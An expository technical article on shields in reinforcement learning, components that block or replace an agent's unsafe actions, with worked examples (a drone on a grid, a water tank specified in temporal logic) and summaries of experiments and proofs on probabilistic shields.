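# Action-override shields for reinforcement learning: how a safety component can veto or replace an agent's chosen action

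## What a shield does and what it needs to know

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. A shield is a separate component that checks each action the agent proposes and blocks or replaces any that could lead to an outcome the designers have forbidden. Control engineers call a component with the same role a safety filter. An override occurs when the system executes a different action from the one the agent proposed.

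### The learning loop and its lack of guarantees

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment and picks an action. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that it picks action a in state s. The standard mathematical description of this process is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) write as a tuple (S, A, T, r, γ) in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T(s, a, s') is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s', r is the reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on.

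That objective does not rule out any particular event. An agent without a model of its environment learns that an action is harmful by trying it. For this reason, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, call safety especially hard for such "model-free" methods. A failed attempt can destroy a physical robot, whereas in a simulator it wastes computing time. Even after training, the policy maximises an average, so it may accept a small chance of disaster for a large enough reward. It may also meet states that training never covered.

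The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something unsafe happens. Krasowski and colleagues list several problems with this: a hand-written reward can overlook a detail that the agent then exploits, a correct reward can still produce a policy that fails in unfamiliar states, and the agent may learn to act safely while neglecting its task. Even when the penalty works, it lowers the risk only after training. Constrained reinforcement learning instead measures harm with a separate cost signal, and the agent maximises reward while keeping the expected cost under a limit. But a limit on an average still allows individual bad runs, and Könighofer and colleagues note that this method also gives no guarantee during learning. A large advantage of both remedies is that they don't require anyone to write a model of the environment. Krasowski and colleagues consider them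 promising wherever unsafe actions do no major damage.

A shield blocks unsafe actions at run time, regardless of what the agent has learned so far. Its designers must supply a safety specification, which is a formal statement of what must never happen, and enough knowledge of the environment to tell which actions could lead to it.

### Where the shield sits and how it intervenes

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two positions for a shield. In pre-shielding ("preemptive" in the paper), the shield comes before the agent and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. In post-shielding ("post-posed"), the agent chooses freely and the shield corrects unsafe choices.

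In practice, pre-shields and post-shields differ in how much access to the learning algorithm they require. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an article in the November 2025 *Communications of the ACM*, notes that pre-shielding is easy with versions of common algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, that accept a list of forbidden actions. Without such a version, it can be awkward. A post-shield requires no access to the algorithm, so it can be added to a policy that has already been trained, and the agent needs no information about it. However, it blurs the link between the action the agent proposed and the action that was rewarded, which can disturb learning. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest letting the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield executes the first safe one.

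In either position, the core of the shield is a yes-or-no check. Krasowski and colleagues write it as a function φ(s, a) ∈ {0, 1}, which is 1 if the shield has verified action a as safe in state s and 0 otherwise. An action that gets a 0 may still be safe, because 0 means only that the shield has not verified it. The check must never return 1 for an unsafe action.

Three kinds of intervention follow from the check.

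**Masking** removes the rejected actions from the menu. The probabilities of the remaining actions keep their proportions and again add up to one:

π_m(a|s) = φ(s, a) · π(a|s) / (sum of π(â|s) over all actions â with φ(s, â) = 1)

If a policy gives three actions the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the check rejects the 0.5 action, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

**Replacement** keeps a verified action and swaps a rejected one for a' = ψ(s), where the function ψ returns a verified action for every state. This function can pick at random from the verified actions or call a failsafe controller, such as one that always brakes.

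**Projection** swaps a rejected action for the nearest verified one:

a' = argmin dist(a, â) over all â, subject to φ(s, â) = 1

An agent that asks for an acceleration of 3 where the check allows at most 2 gets 2.

These interventions differ in how much the shield has to work out at each step. With masking, it must check a large share of the available actions, because an agent with only one or two permitted actions cannot explore. With replacement by a failsafe controller, it must check only the proposed action and have one action already known to be safe. Krasowski and colleagues regard replacement as the only feasible option when there is too little time to work out the whole set of safe actions. With projection, the shield must solve an optimisation problem at every step, and it needs a sensible measure of distance between actions, which may not exist if the actions are unrelated.

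### Why checking the next state is not enough

φ must check more than whether the next state breaks the rule. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows why with the example of a delivery drone that moves from cell to cell on a grid. Numbers mark the columns from west to east, and letters mark the rows from south to north. Buildings occupy cells 5A and 5B, and the wind blows from the south-west, so it may push the drone one cell east when the drone moves north.

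A drone is in cell 4A, directly beside a building. If it flies north, it ends up in 4B or, with a gust, in 5B, which is a building. If it flies east, it hits a building with or without a gust. The drone has not crashed yet, but neither move is sure to avoid a collision. The mistake was the earlier move east from 3A. That move ends in 4A or 4B, and neither is a building, so a shield that looked only one state ahead would have allowed it. In 4A, the same shield would have had no move left to permit. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before any sensor could report a fall.

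The shield needs to know the states from which the agent can choose actions that keep the system safe from then on. In the article, a state is dangerous if the environment can force the system from there into a forbidden state, whatever the agent does. The remaining states form the safe set. Game theorists call this set the winning region, because computing it amounts to solving a game between the agent and the environment. Control theorists call it a controlled-invariant set.

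The computation runs backwards from the disaster:

- Start a list with the forbidden states.
- Add every state in which each action open to the agent has at least one possible outcome on the list.
- Go through the states again, because the longer list may now catch some that escaped before.
- Stop when a pass adds nothing. The states that never made it onto the list are the safe set.

In the drone's grid, the first pass finds 4A. The second pass finds cells from which the wind can force a collision in two moves, and the third finds those from which it can do so in three. The running time grows only linearly with the size of the graph of states and moves.

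The rule for adding a state treats the two sides differently: *every* action of the agent, but only *one* outcome of the environment. Probabilities do not enter into it. A gust that comes once in a million flights counts exactly as much as one that comes every afternoon, which makes the result robust and sometimes far too cautious. (Shields that accept a small, stated risk exist for that reason.)

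### The induction behind the guarantee

The shield permits an action only if every possible successor state lies in the safe set. If the system starts in the safe set, its starting state breaks no rule and, by the definition of the set, offers at least one permitted action. Any permitted action leads to another state in the safe set, so the same reasoning applies at every later step. Krasowski and colleagues prove this by the same induction for episodes with a last step, where the final state needs only to satisfy the specification because nothing follows it.

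The shield's guarantee does not depend on the agent's policy. It holds even if the agent has just started training, acts at random or has a badly chosen reward, and regardless of whether or how quickly learning converges.

This argument depends on its premises. If the system is outside the safe set, the induction has no starting point, and designers have to provide a fallback such as braking, landing or taking the least risky action available. If the safe set is empty, no shield exists, and the only practical course is to weaken the specification. The argument also covers every possible successor state, and the shield needs a model to predict these states because it cannot observe them in advance.

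### The conformant model

Krasowski and colleagues require this model to be conformant, which means that it includes every safety-relevant behaviour possible in the real system, whether uncertainty about that behaviour comes from chance or from the designers' ignorance. A conformant model may also include behaviours that the real system never shows. For example, if the wind only blows from the south-west, a model in which it can push the drone in any direction is still conformant, but the shield built from it will block some safe moves. A model without wind is not conformant, and its shield would let the drone fly into 4A.

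A shield's model of the environment can be crude as long as it is conservative. Alshiekh and colleagues allow a finite abstraction of an environment that has infinitely many states or that the designers know only roughly. The model can omit anything that doesn't affect safety. For the drone, the *Communications of the ACM* article suggests omitting the temperature and the destination. These omissions matter because the number of states grows quickly. Ten machines with five states each have nearly ten million joint states. The article reports shields for environments with billions of states but notes that real applications may require far more.

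In the proof by Alshiekh and colleagues, a shielded run can break the specification only after the environment does something the abstraction excludes, and the guarantee no longer holds after that point. Their claim that the shield interferes as little as possible also depends on the abstraction. Each action the shield blocks would risk a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction, but the agent may not be in that environment.

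A shield also cannot detect errors in its model. If the designers have marked a hazardous state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it, and no shield can ensure that a camera has correctly recognised the object in front of it. Designers often weaken the specification when other people are involved. In work on automated driving, a collision that another road user makes inevitable does not count as a violation, so "provably safe" means something narrower than a passenger might suppose. Krasowski and colleagues say that provably safe reinforcement learning is not applicable where no conformant model is available.

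### Origins

The idea behind shields predates the name. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, studied systems that change state when events occur. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, recall how the theory divided events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable ones, which it cannot. In the later drone example, the drone's moves are controllable and the wind is uncontrollable. A supervisor could often satisfy the specification by disabling everything, so the goal is to find the one that leaves the system as much freedom as the specification allows. Such a supervisor is called maximally permissive, a term still used in work on shields. Early reactions to the theory ranged from indifference to hostility. One anonymous reviewer wrote that finite automata "have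 no place in control engineering", and the paper was accepted only by the third journal.

The word "shield" comes from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) considered circuits that are too complex to verify or come from suppliers who do not share the source code. They proposed leaving the circuit unchanged and attaching a small component that enforces a few critical properties. In their example, traffic lights where a highway meets a farm road must never show green to both roads at once, and must show red to both when an emergency vehicle approaches. A component that always showed red would satisfy these rules but be useless, so the shield must also change the output only when necessary and as little as possible. Earlier enforcement methods could halt a program or delay its actions until they proved safe. A traffic light cannot wait, so the shield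 has to correct each output immediately, without knowing what comes next.

Alshiekh and colleagues applied this construction to reinforcement learning in 2017. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) used theorem proving to develop a related design, which they called "justified speculative control". They start with a computer-checked proof that a controller with several permitted actions is safe for a given physical model, and derive two run-time tests from it. A controller monitor checks whether the proof covers an action, and a model monitor checks whether the last observed transition fits the model's equations. As long as it fits, the agent may choose only actions that the proof covers. If it doesn't fit, the proof no longer applies and the agent may try any action, which is why the control is called "speculative".

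Fulton and Platzer's test used a simulated car following another car. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policies from 12,848 starting states. The policy from ordinary learning crashed from 10,492 of them, and the policy learned under the monitors crashed from none. However, the monitored car kept a steady distance in only 473 cases and fell too far behind in the other 12,375. The ordinary learner was also a weak baseline, because its crash count had hardly changed since step 1,000. Fulton and Platzer then deliberately broke the model's assumptions by shifting the cars' relative position at random with a probability of 5 per cent. The policy learned under the monitors now crashed from 5 starting states. At 50 per cent, it crashed from 41. A version that rewarded the agent, whenever the model failed, for steering back towards states the model described crashed from 34.

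*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds on this approach and derives a monitor for state and action and a fallback policy from each proof. In one example, a train's controller can only brake or accelerate, and the monitor checks a condition taken from the proven controller before it allows the train to accelerate.

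## The water tank: a shield computed from a temporal-logic rule

Alshiekh and colleagues explain their construction with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Once a second, an agent sets the inflow valve to open or closed. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and the agent cannot control how much. The tank must never overflow or run dry. Each valve setting must also last at least three seconds, because frequent switching wears out the valve.

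A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way the engineers do not know. The agent has to learn an energy-efficient way to run the tank. The engineers do know the tank's capacity, the range of the flows and the rule about the valve, and these are enough to compute a shield.

### The rule in temporal logic

The tank's safety specification is a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about how a system behaves over time. An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, which is an endless sequence of time steps with a list of the facts that hold at each one. Besides ordinary connectives such as ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then", the language has four main temporal operators:

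- X p means that p holds at the next step.
- G p means that p holds now and at every later step.
- F p means that p holds now or at some later step.
- p U q means that q holds at some point and that p holds at every step until then.

Operators can follow one another. XX p concerns the step after next, and GF p means that p holds again and again without end. The tank's formula has four parts:

```
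  G(level > 0)
∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))
```

The first two lines forbid the tank from being empty or overflowing. Under the third line, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that, for a total of three closed seconds. The last line is the same rule for opening.

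The whole formula is a safety property, which means that any trace that violates it does so at a definite step and nothing later can undo the violation. A shield can therefore work backwards from the violation to the last step at which the agent could have avoided it.

### From the formula to the shield

A standard algorithm turns such a formula into a safety automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the trace one step at a time and enters an error state as soon as the trace breaks the rule. Besides the error state, the tank's automaton has six states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has stayed that way for one second, two, or three or more. Switching the valve after only one or two seconds leads to the error state, as does a level below 1 litre or above 99. The automaton distinguishes only between levels that are too low, acceptable and too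 high.

A second automaton describes the tank itself. It has 100 states, one for each litre, as shown in the diagram in the conference version by Alshiekh and colleagues. With the valve open, the level may stay the same (1 litre in, 1 litre out) or rise by up to 2 litres (2 in, none out). With the valve closed, it may stay the same or fall by up to 1 litre. Any other change leads to the model's own error state, which means that the real tank has done something the engineers had ruled out. The model leaves out the heater and contains no probabilities.

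The next step combines the two machines. Each state of the combined machine is a pair, such as "level 3, valve open for at least three seconds", and there are 6 × 100 = 600 pairs. Alshiekh and colleagues add two merged states, an error state for all pairs in which the rule has been broken and a "paradise state" for all pairs in which the tank has departed from the model, which brings the total to 602.

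These 602 states are the positions in a safety game. In each round, the environment picks the next observation of the water level and the system picks a valve setting. The system loses if play ever reaches the error state. The backward computation described for the drone then finds the safe set, which here includes most of the states.

Listing, for each state, the valve settings that keep the system in the safe set whatever the next water level is gives a pre-shield. A post-shield uses the same list and replaces any unlisted setting with a fixed setting from the list. Computing the tank's shield took less than a second.

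### The limits of 4 and 93 litres

The tank's shield does not let the agent open a closed valve when the level is above 93 litres, or close an open one when the level is below 4. These limits follow from the flows and the three-second rule, although the specification does not state them, and anyone can check them by counting in whole litres.

Suppose the agent opens the valve at level 93. The valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 2 litres a second flow in and possibly nothing flows out. The level can reach 93 + 6 = 99, which is allowed, and the valve can then close to stop it rising further. From level 94, the same three seconds could bring the tank to 100, which is not allowed.

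At the lower end, if the valve closes at level 4, the tank can lose 1 litre a second for three seconds, leaving 1 litre. The valve can then open again, and the level can't fall further because at least 1 litre a second flows in and at most 1 flows out. Closing the valve at level 3 could empty the tank.

The same argument appears as a path in the game graph. After the agent closes the valve at level 3, the level may drop to 2 and then to 1, by which time the valve has been closed for two seconds. Opening the valve then would break the three-second rule, and leaving it closed might let the tank run dry. The backward computation marks this state as lost, then the state before it, and so reaches the decision to close the valve at level 3. The tank might not run dry after that decision if little water flows out, but the shield cannot assume that the outflow will be low.

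Both limits apply to changing the valve's setting. A valve that is already open may stay open up to level 97, because one more second adds at most 2 litres. So at 95 litres the agent may leave an open valve open but may not open a closed one. The agent cannot work out from the level alone which actions the shield will permit, so Alshiekh and colleagues assume that the agent also observes the shield's state. The agent doesn't need this extra information if the rule concerns only the current situation, as "never hit a wall" does, and the agent's observation determines the model's state.

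### What the two proofs establish

Each state of the combined machine pairs a state of the rule automaton with a state of the model. The correctness proof applies the induction over the safe set to these pairs, which shows that the run stays inside the safe set and that the agent always has an action available. The safe set contains no pair in which the rule has been broken while the environment still matches the model, so a violation can occur only after the environment has departed from the model.

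The proof of minimal interference has to show that the shield blocks an action only when necessary. Alshiekh and colleagues take a blocked action and construct an environment in which blocking it was right, where everything the model allows happens with positive probability. Since the shield blocked the action, some sequence of moves that the model allows would lead to a violation however the agent acted afterwards. A violation of a safety property takes finitely many steps, so this sequence also has positive probability. If the shield had permitted the action, the agent could not have removed the risk through its later behaviour.

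For the tank, in one such environment the level stays the same or falls by 1 litre with equal probability each second while the valve is closed. An agent that closes the valve at level 3 then runs the tank dry one time in eight. The real tank may be much less dangerous. If its outflow never exceeded half a litre a second, closing the valve at level 3 would leave at least 1.5 litres, but the shield would still block it. The proof shows only that no shield could permit more and still be correct for every tank that fits the model. Engineers who want a less restrictive shield have to supply a more precise model.

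### Why a departure from the model counts as a win

The system wins the game if it reaches the paradise state, even though the real tank may be about to overflow. The construction would not work without this rule, because if a departure from the model counted as a loss, the environment could win from any state by departing, for example by pouring in 50 litres at once. The safe set would then be empty and there would be no shield. With the rule, the shield only has to work in environments that match the model.

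The shield's guarantee can lapse when the model is wrong. Suppose a faulty valve lets in 3 litres a second. The agent opens it at level 93, which the shield permits, and a second later the level is 96. The model allows a rise of at most 2 litres, so the game is now in the paradise state. Every action from there counts as winning, so the shield permits them all. With no outflow, the tank will overflow two seconds later unless the agent happens to close the valve.

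When the environment does something the model doesn't allow, the model automaton enters its own error state, and the shield's state records this. Engineers could use that as an alarm, but it would go off only after the unexpected behavior.

### The experiments of 2017

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on small simulated tasks. Two of these were grid worlds where a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. The first grid had 9 × 9 cells, with walls and four bombs, and the robot was not allowed to crash or to stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Computing the shield took 2 seconds. The second grid had 15 × 9 cells, and the robot had to avoid the walls and an opponent that circled the centre. Computing this shield took 0.6 seconds. Both shields used an exact model of the grid.

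The grid-world experiments also tested ranked action lists. A post-shield executes the first safe action on the agent's list, or picks its own if none is safe. A list gives the agent more influence over what is executed. It also lets the agent learn more from each step, because the agent can update its estimate for every rejected action as well as for the executed one. If all three actions on a list are unsafe, for example, the agent can make four updates, compared with two when the list has only one action and it is unsafe.

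In the larger grid, the researchers compared lists of one and three actions, each with and without a penalty for rejected actions. Only the agent with a list of three and no penalty found the best route. In the smaller grid, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for crashing never earned as much reward as the shielded agent, which used a list of three. The shielded agents also tended to learn faster, and only unshielded agents received negative rewards.

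In the driving task, a car had to circle a block clockwise in an area of 480 × 480 pixels without hitting a wall. It moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield's only input was whether a wall was less than 60 pixels away on each side, and computing the shield took 2 seconds. The agent used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-term reward of each action. It learned faster with the shield and never crashed, whereas the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

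For the tank, the researchers chose an energy curve with several local minima and tried two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA. Both found the best policy with and without the shield, but much faster with it.

Shielding had little effect on how the agent's score developed during training in Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine collects divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield enforced that rule and another against surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board, and the agent kept both throughout. The agent saw only the screen, while the shield read the depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need reliable instruments to measure these.

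The 2018 conference version uses a maze modelled on Pac-Man instead of Seaquest. Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shield for the maze in less than 7 seconds, and the shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode.

These results are weak evidence about learning speed because they consist of learning curves on small problems, and the paper doesn't state how many runs each curve represents. A later demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, averaged over five runs, also showed faster learning with a shield. A drone had to deliver a package while avoiding buildings and a second drone, which was modelled as trying to collide with it. The shielded agent never collided and converged in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed, although the unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward. The article attributes the faster learning to the shield taking over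 the difficult part of the task, which was avoiding the second drone. It also warns that shields can slow learning, since some experience of unsafe states may help an agent generalise.

### Seaquest with a wrong oxygen model

All of the 2017 experiments used models that matched their simulators. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, returned to Seaquest to see what happens when the model is wrong. Their abstraction assumed that the submarine loses one unit of oxygen per step under water. This was true in the game used for training, but the researchers tested the agents in an altered game where oxygen drained twice as fast once it had reached a certain level.

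Each type of agent trained five times, for 10 million steps. During training, agents with a shield built from the original model obeyed the oxygen rule in every episode, while unshielded agents obeyed it in 19 per cent. In the altered game, the same shield failed in every episode, and a simpler hand-written shield failed in 99 per cent. Agents with a shield built from the corrected model never broke the rule.

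Georgescu and colleagues propose repairing the shield while the system is running. A monitor compares each observation with the assumptions behind the shield. If an assumption fails, the system pauses the agent, and a logic-learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened. If no shield can meet the guarantees under these weaker assumptions, the program weakens the guarantees as well. The system then computes a new shield. This shield also never failed in the altered game, and nobody had to know about the faster drain in advance.

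Georgescu and colleagues write their specifications in GR(1) because they need to compute new shields quickly during operation. GR(1) is a part of LTL in which every specification has the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the system satisfies these guarantees". Building a controller from a GR(1) specification takes polynomial time, while for LTL as a whole the time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Even so, the researchers warn that the repair loop can become a bottleneck if specifications are large or repairs are frequent.

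Repairs to the self-repairing shield lowered the agents' reward, from an average of 225 points in training to 59 in the altered game. Two constrained-learning methods without a shield also followed the oxygen rule in every episode of the altered game, although they were given no information about the change. But their policies were so cautious that they earned only about 20 points in either game.

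The second test simulates a mine where a pump must run after the water has risen too high and must stay off after methane has appeared, because it could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they did, the two rules contradicted each other and the original shield had no action left to permit. The repaired specification requires pumping only when there is no methane. Agents with the self-repairing shield complied with it in every test, while a fixed shield that let the agent's action through in such deadlocks scored zero. But both scores measure compliance with the weakened rule. Repair always allows the shield to continue because it can drop part of what the engineers asked for, so a person still has to judge whether that part was expendable.

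### Goals that the agent must eventually reach

The tank's rule specifies what must never happen. Suppose the engineers also want the level to reach 90 litres at some point, which in LTL is F(level ≥ 90). This is a liveness property. No finite record can show that the system has violated it, because the tank could still fill up later. Adding a deadline, as in "reach 90 litres within ten minutes", makes it a safety property, because a ten-minute record is enough to show a violation.

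Under the tank's model, no shield could enforce the goal with no deadline either. With the valve open, water may flow in and out at 1 litre a second for ever, so that the level never rises. The engineers have to add an assumption, for example that the level will eventually rise if the valve stays open. Georgescu and colleagues had the same problem in the mine when they required that high water always clears eventually. The methane might never go away, so they had to assume that there would always be another two consecutive steps without it.

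Even with such an assumption, the method that works for "never overflow" fails for "eventually reach 90". A safety shield permits every action after which success is still possible. Keeping the valve closed for one more second never makes 90 litres unreachable, so the shield permits it every second, even though keeping it closed forever breaks the rule. The shield has to override the agent at some point, but the rule sets no deadline, and whenever the shield steps in, the agent might have been about to open the valve on its own.

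One way around this is to block only the actions that would make the goal impossible and rely on the agent to reach it. In an example from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the shield stops a drone from draining its battery before it arrives. This is enough if the agent keeps taking occasional random actions, because it will eventually try the ones that lead to the goal. The GR(1) shields of Georgescu and colleagues likewise keep the goal achievable without enforcing it, so an agent with no reason to pursue the goal may never reach it.

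### Strategy templates

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a post-shield that does enforce such goals. It works on a trained policy that assigns a probability to each action, and gradually shifts these probabilities towards the goal instead of overriding a single action.

The shield relies on a strategy template, which an algorithm computes from the goal and from the graph of possible moves. It needs no transition probabilities or rewards. A template sorts the moves that matter into three groups:

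- **Unsafe** moves are ones the agent must never make.
- **Co-live** moves are ones it may make only finitely often.
- **Live groups** are sets of moves that bring the agent closer to the goal. If the agent keeps returning to the places where such a set is available, it must keep using moves from the set.

A template thus turns a promise about the distant future into local duties that the shield can check against the past. It does this with counters. For each co-live move, it counts how often the agent has made the move. For each live group, it counts how often the agent has had the chance to use the group since it last did so. If the policy gives action a the probability μ(a), the shield replaces it with a weight:

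- 0, if a is unsafe
- μ(a) − γ · (times the agent has made the move), if a is co-live
- μ(a) + γ · (chances missed), if a belongs to a live group

Other actions keep their original weight, and negative weights count as 0. The shield scales the weights so that they add up to one, sets any probability at or below a threshold θ to zero, and scales again. γ controls how strongly the shield influences the choice of action, and operators can change it while the system is running. They might raise γ when a robot with a low battery has to get to the charging station.

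Suppose a robot has probability 0.9 of staying where it earns rewards and 0.1 of moving towards the charger. Let γ be 0.1 and θ be 0.05. After ten missed chances, the weight of moving has risen to 1.1 and that of staying is still 0.9, so the robot moves with probability 0.55. After 170 missed chances, the probability of staying has fallen to 0.05 and the shield removes that option. With γ at 1, this happens after 17 missed chances.

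The threshold makes the guarantee strict, because without it staying would become ever less likely but always remain possible. Anand and colleagues prove that a shielded policy achieves the goal if it starts from a state where the goal is achievable and initially gives every action a positive probability. The guarantee holds either for every possible run or with probability one, depending on how the designers compute the template.

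Anand and colleagues also prove that if the goal is achievable from every state, a small enough γ and θ keep the discounted reward as close to that of the original policy as the designers like. The corresponding result for average reward also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other. In that case, they point out, a policy that gives every action a positive probability will keep visiting the goal even without a shield, though perhaps extremely rarely. The shield lets the designers control how often those visits happen.

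Their main experiment measured this on 383 randomly generated grids with 5 to 13 cells on each side. A robot had learned to maximise its average reward, and the shield had to make it keep visiting certain other cells. Each run lasted 100,000 steps. For comparison, the researchers made the same policy's choices slightly more random. At similar levels of reward, the shielded robot visited the required cells much more often. The randomised robot reached them only by accident, and its visits stayed very infrequent even when it gave up more reward. Raising γ led to more visits and less reward, and the trade-off was steeper in grids where the rewards lay far from the required cells.

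The researchers did not compare their shield with earlier ones, because they had no access to the two closest tools. They also used the shield to direct a simulated lunar lander to its landing pad. The lander had already learned to touch down safely, but not necessarily on the pad. They provide recordings of this test but no success rates. The lander moves through continuous space, so they first had to divide that space into a grid, and the template's guarantee applies to the grid.

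## A drone in wind: shields that permit a small risk

A shield with absolute guarantees, like the water tank's, is impractical where a rare failure can never be ruled out. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of sensors and actuators, which rarely fail but can cause a catastrophe when they do. Assuming that they never fail is too optimistic, but if the model allows a failure at every step, the shield can't permit any useful action. A probabilistic shield accounts for the likelihood of each outcome and permits an action if the risk of failure stays within a threshold.

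### The drone demonstration

In one of the article's demonstrations, a drone has to deliver a package on a grid without hitting a building. Each cell has its own wind direction, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the wind moves the drone in that direction.

To decide which moves to permit, the shield needs to know how safe the drone could still be after each one. Let x(s, h) be the lowest crash probability that any policy can achieve from cell s within the next h steps. If s is a building, x(s, h) is 1. For any other cell, x(s, 0) is 0, and with at least one step to go

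x(s, h) = min over actions a of [ sum over s' of T(s, a, s') · x(s', h − 1) ]

The computation starts at h = 1 and works up to the full horizon. Its running time grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

Cell 4A, beside the buildings in 5A and 5B, shows what the recursion does. With a 5 per cent chance of displacement, the two moves considered earlier have these risks:

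- East: 0.95 · x(5A, h − 1) + 0.05 · x(5B, h − 1) = 1
- North: 0.95 · x(4B, h − 1) + 0.05 · x(5B, h − 1) = 0.95 · x(4B, h − 1) + 0.05

If the drone can leave 4B without further risk, x(4A, h) is 0.05. Flying east from 3A leads to 4A with probability 0.95, so that move has a risk of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 permits it, while shields with thresholds of 0.03 or 0 do not.

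The horizon has to be finite in many applications, because an event with a small chance of happening at every step will eventually happen with probability one. Over an unlimited horizon, the shield would be almost as restrictive as one that accepts no risk. The article suggests using the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes as the horizon.

Using a horizon of 20 steps, the researchers trained one agent without a shield and others with pre-shields whose thresholds were 0, 0.03 and 0.05. The unshielded agent learned the shortest and narrowest route, which passed close to the buildings and had a relatively high risk of collision. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, the agent still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With a threshold of 0, it took the longest route, around the building, and ended with a lower reward.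 The agents allowed some risk learned faster and earned more than both the unshielded agent and the agent allowed none. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training.

### How small risks add up

The threshold in this demonstration applies to each decision separately. Before every move, the shield assesses the next 20 steps from the current cell and does not count the risks the drone has already taken. The article illustrates this problem using an agent that can take a safe action A or a risky action B at each step. The specification limits the probability of failure within four steps to 0.1, and any policy that takes B at most once satisfies it.

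Suppose B fails with probability 0.1. At the first step, the shield permits B because the agent could take A from then on, which would keep the total risk at 0.1. As long as nothing goes wrong, the shield permits B at each later step for the same reason. But an agent that takes B three times in a row fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, and one that takes it at all four steps fails with probability 0.344.

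For the drone, 20 moves that each carried a crash risk of 0.05 would give a total crash risk of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. A trained agent would probably avoid such a route because crashes reduce its reward. However, a shield's guarantee has to hold for any agent, and a threshold of 0.05 per decision does not guarantee that at most 5 per cent of flights end in a crash.

The article presents this as a deliberate choice and discusses two alternatives. The shield could forbid B after the agent has taken it, which is how a related method called "permissive policies" handles risk. But such policies are hard to compute, and they restrict an agent because of past risks that did no harm. The shield could also forbid B altogether, which works in this example but in other models can block every action even though safe policies exist.

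The right option depends on what the threshold is meant to limit. A gust the drone has survived no longer matters if the designers want to limit the danger at any given moment, but every risk since take-off counts if they want to limit the share of flights that crash.

### δ-shields

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues had proposed another local test in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020). Their δ-shield compares an action with the safest one available in the same state.

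Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give a formal version of the test. Let V_min(s) be the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from state s, and let Q_min(s, a) be the lowest that remains achievable if the agent takes action a first. The δ-shield permits a if

δ · Q_min(s, a) ≤ V_min(s)

With δ = 0.5, the shield permits an action only if its risk is at most twice the minimum. With δ = 1, it permits only the safest actions, and with δ = 0, it permits every action. The safest action is always permitted, so the agent always has at least one action available.

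But the test does not use the limit in the specification, and Heck and colleagues prove that it can therefore permit actions that break the limit and block actions that stay within it. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and δ is 0.5. If the safest action has a risk of 0.1, the shield also permits an action with a risk of 0.14, which breaks the limit. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks an action with a risk of 0.1, which is within the limit. Whenever some action is free of risk, the shield blocks every risky action for any δ above 0.

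### Why no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive

Better local tests cannot solve the whole problem. Heck and colleagues consider a limit ν on the probability that a run ever fails, counted from its start. They ask for two properties that shields with absolute guarantees have:

- The shield is safe if every policy, once shielded, fails with probability at most ν.
- The shield is maximally permissive if it never changes a policy that already fails with probability at most ν.

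A shield can have both properties at ν = 0, but Heck and colleagues prove that for every ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP for which no shield has both.

Their example for ν = 0.5 has a start state, a left state, a right state, a crash and a safe end. From the start, the agent moves at random to the left or right state, with equal probability. In either state, it can stop, which leads to the safe end, or go, which leads to the crash. A policy that goes on one side and stops on the other crashes with probability 0.5, so it counts as safe, but a policy that goes on both sides always crashes.

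Suppose some shield were both safe and maximally permissive, and apply it to the policy that goes on both sides. Consider what the shield does when a run reaches the left state:

- If it changes "go", it also changes it for the policy that goes on the left and stops on the right, because the two policies have behaved identically up to that point. That policy is safe, so the shield is not maximally permissive.
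- If it leaves "go" unchanged, it must change "go" on the right, or the policy would always crash. It then also changes it for the policy that stops on the left and goes on the right. That policy is safe too, so again the shield is not maximally permissive.

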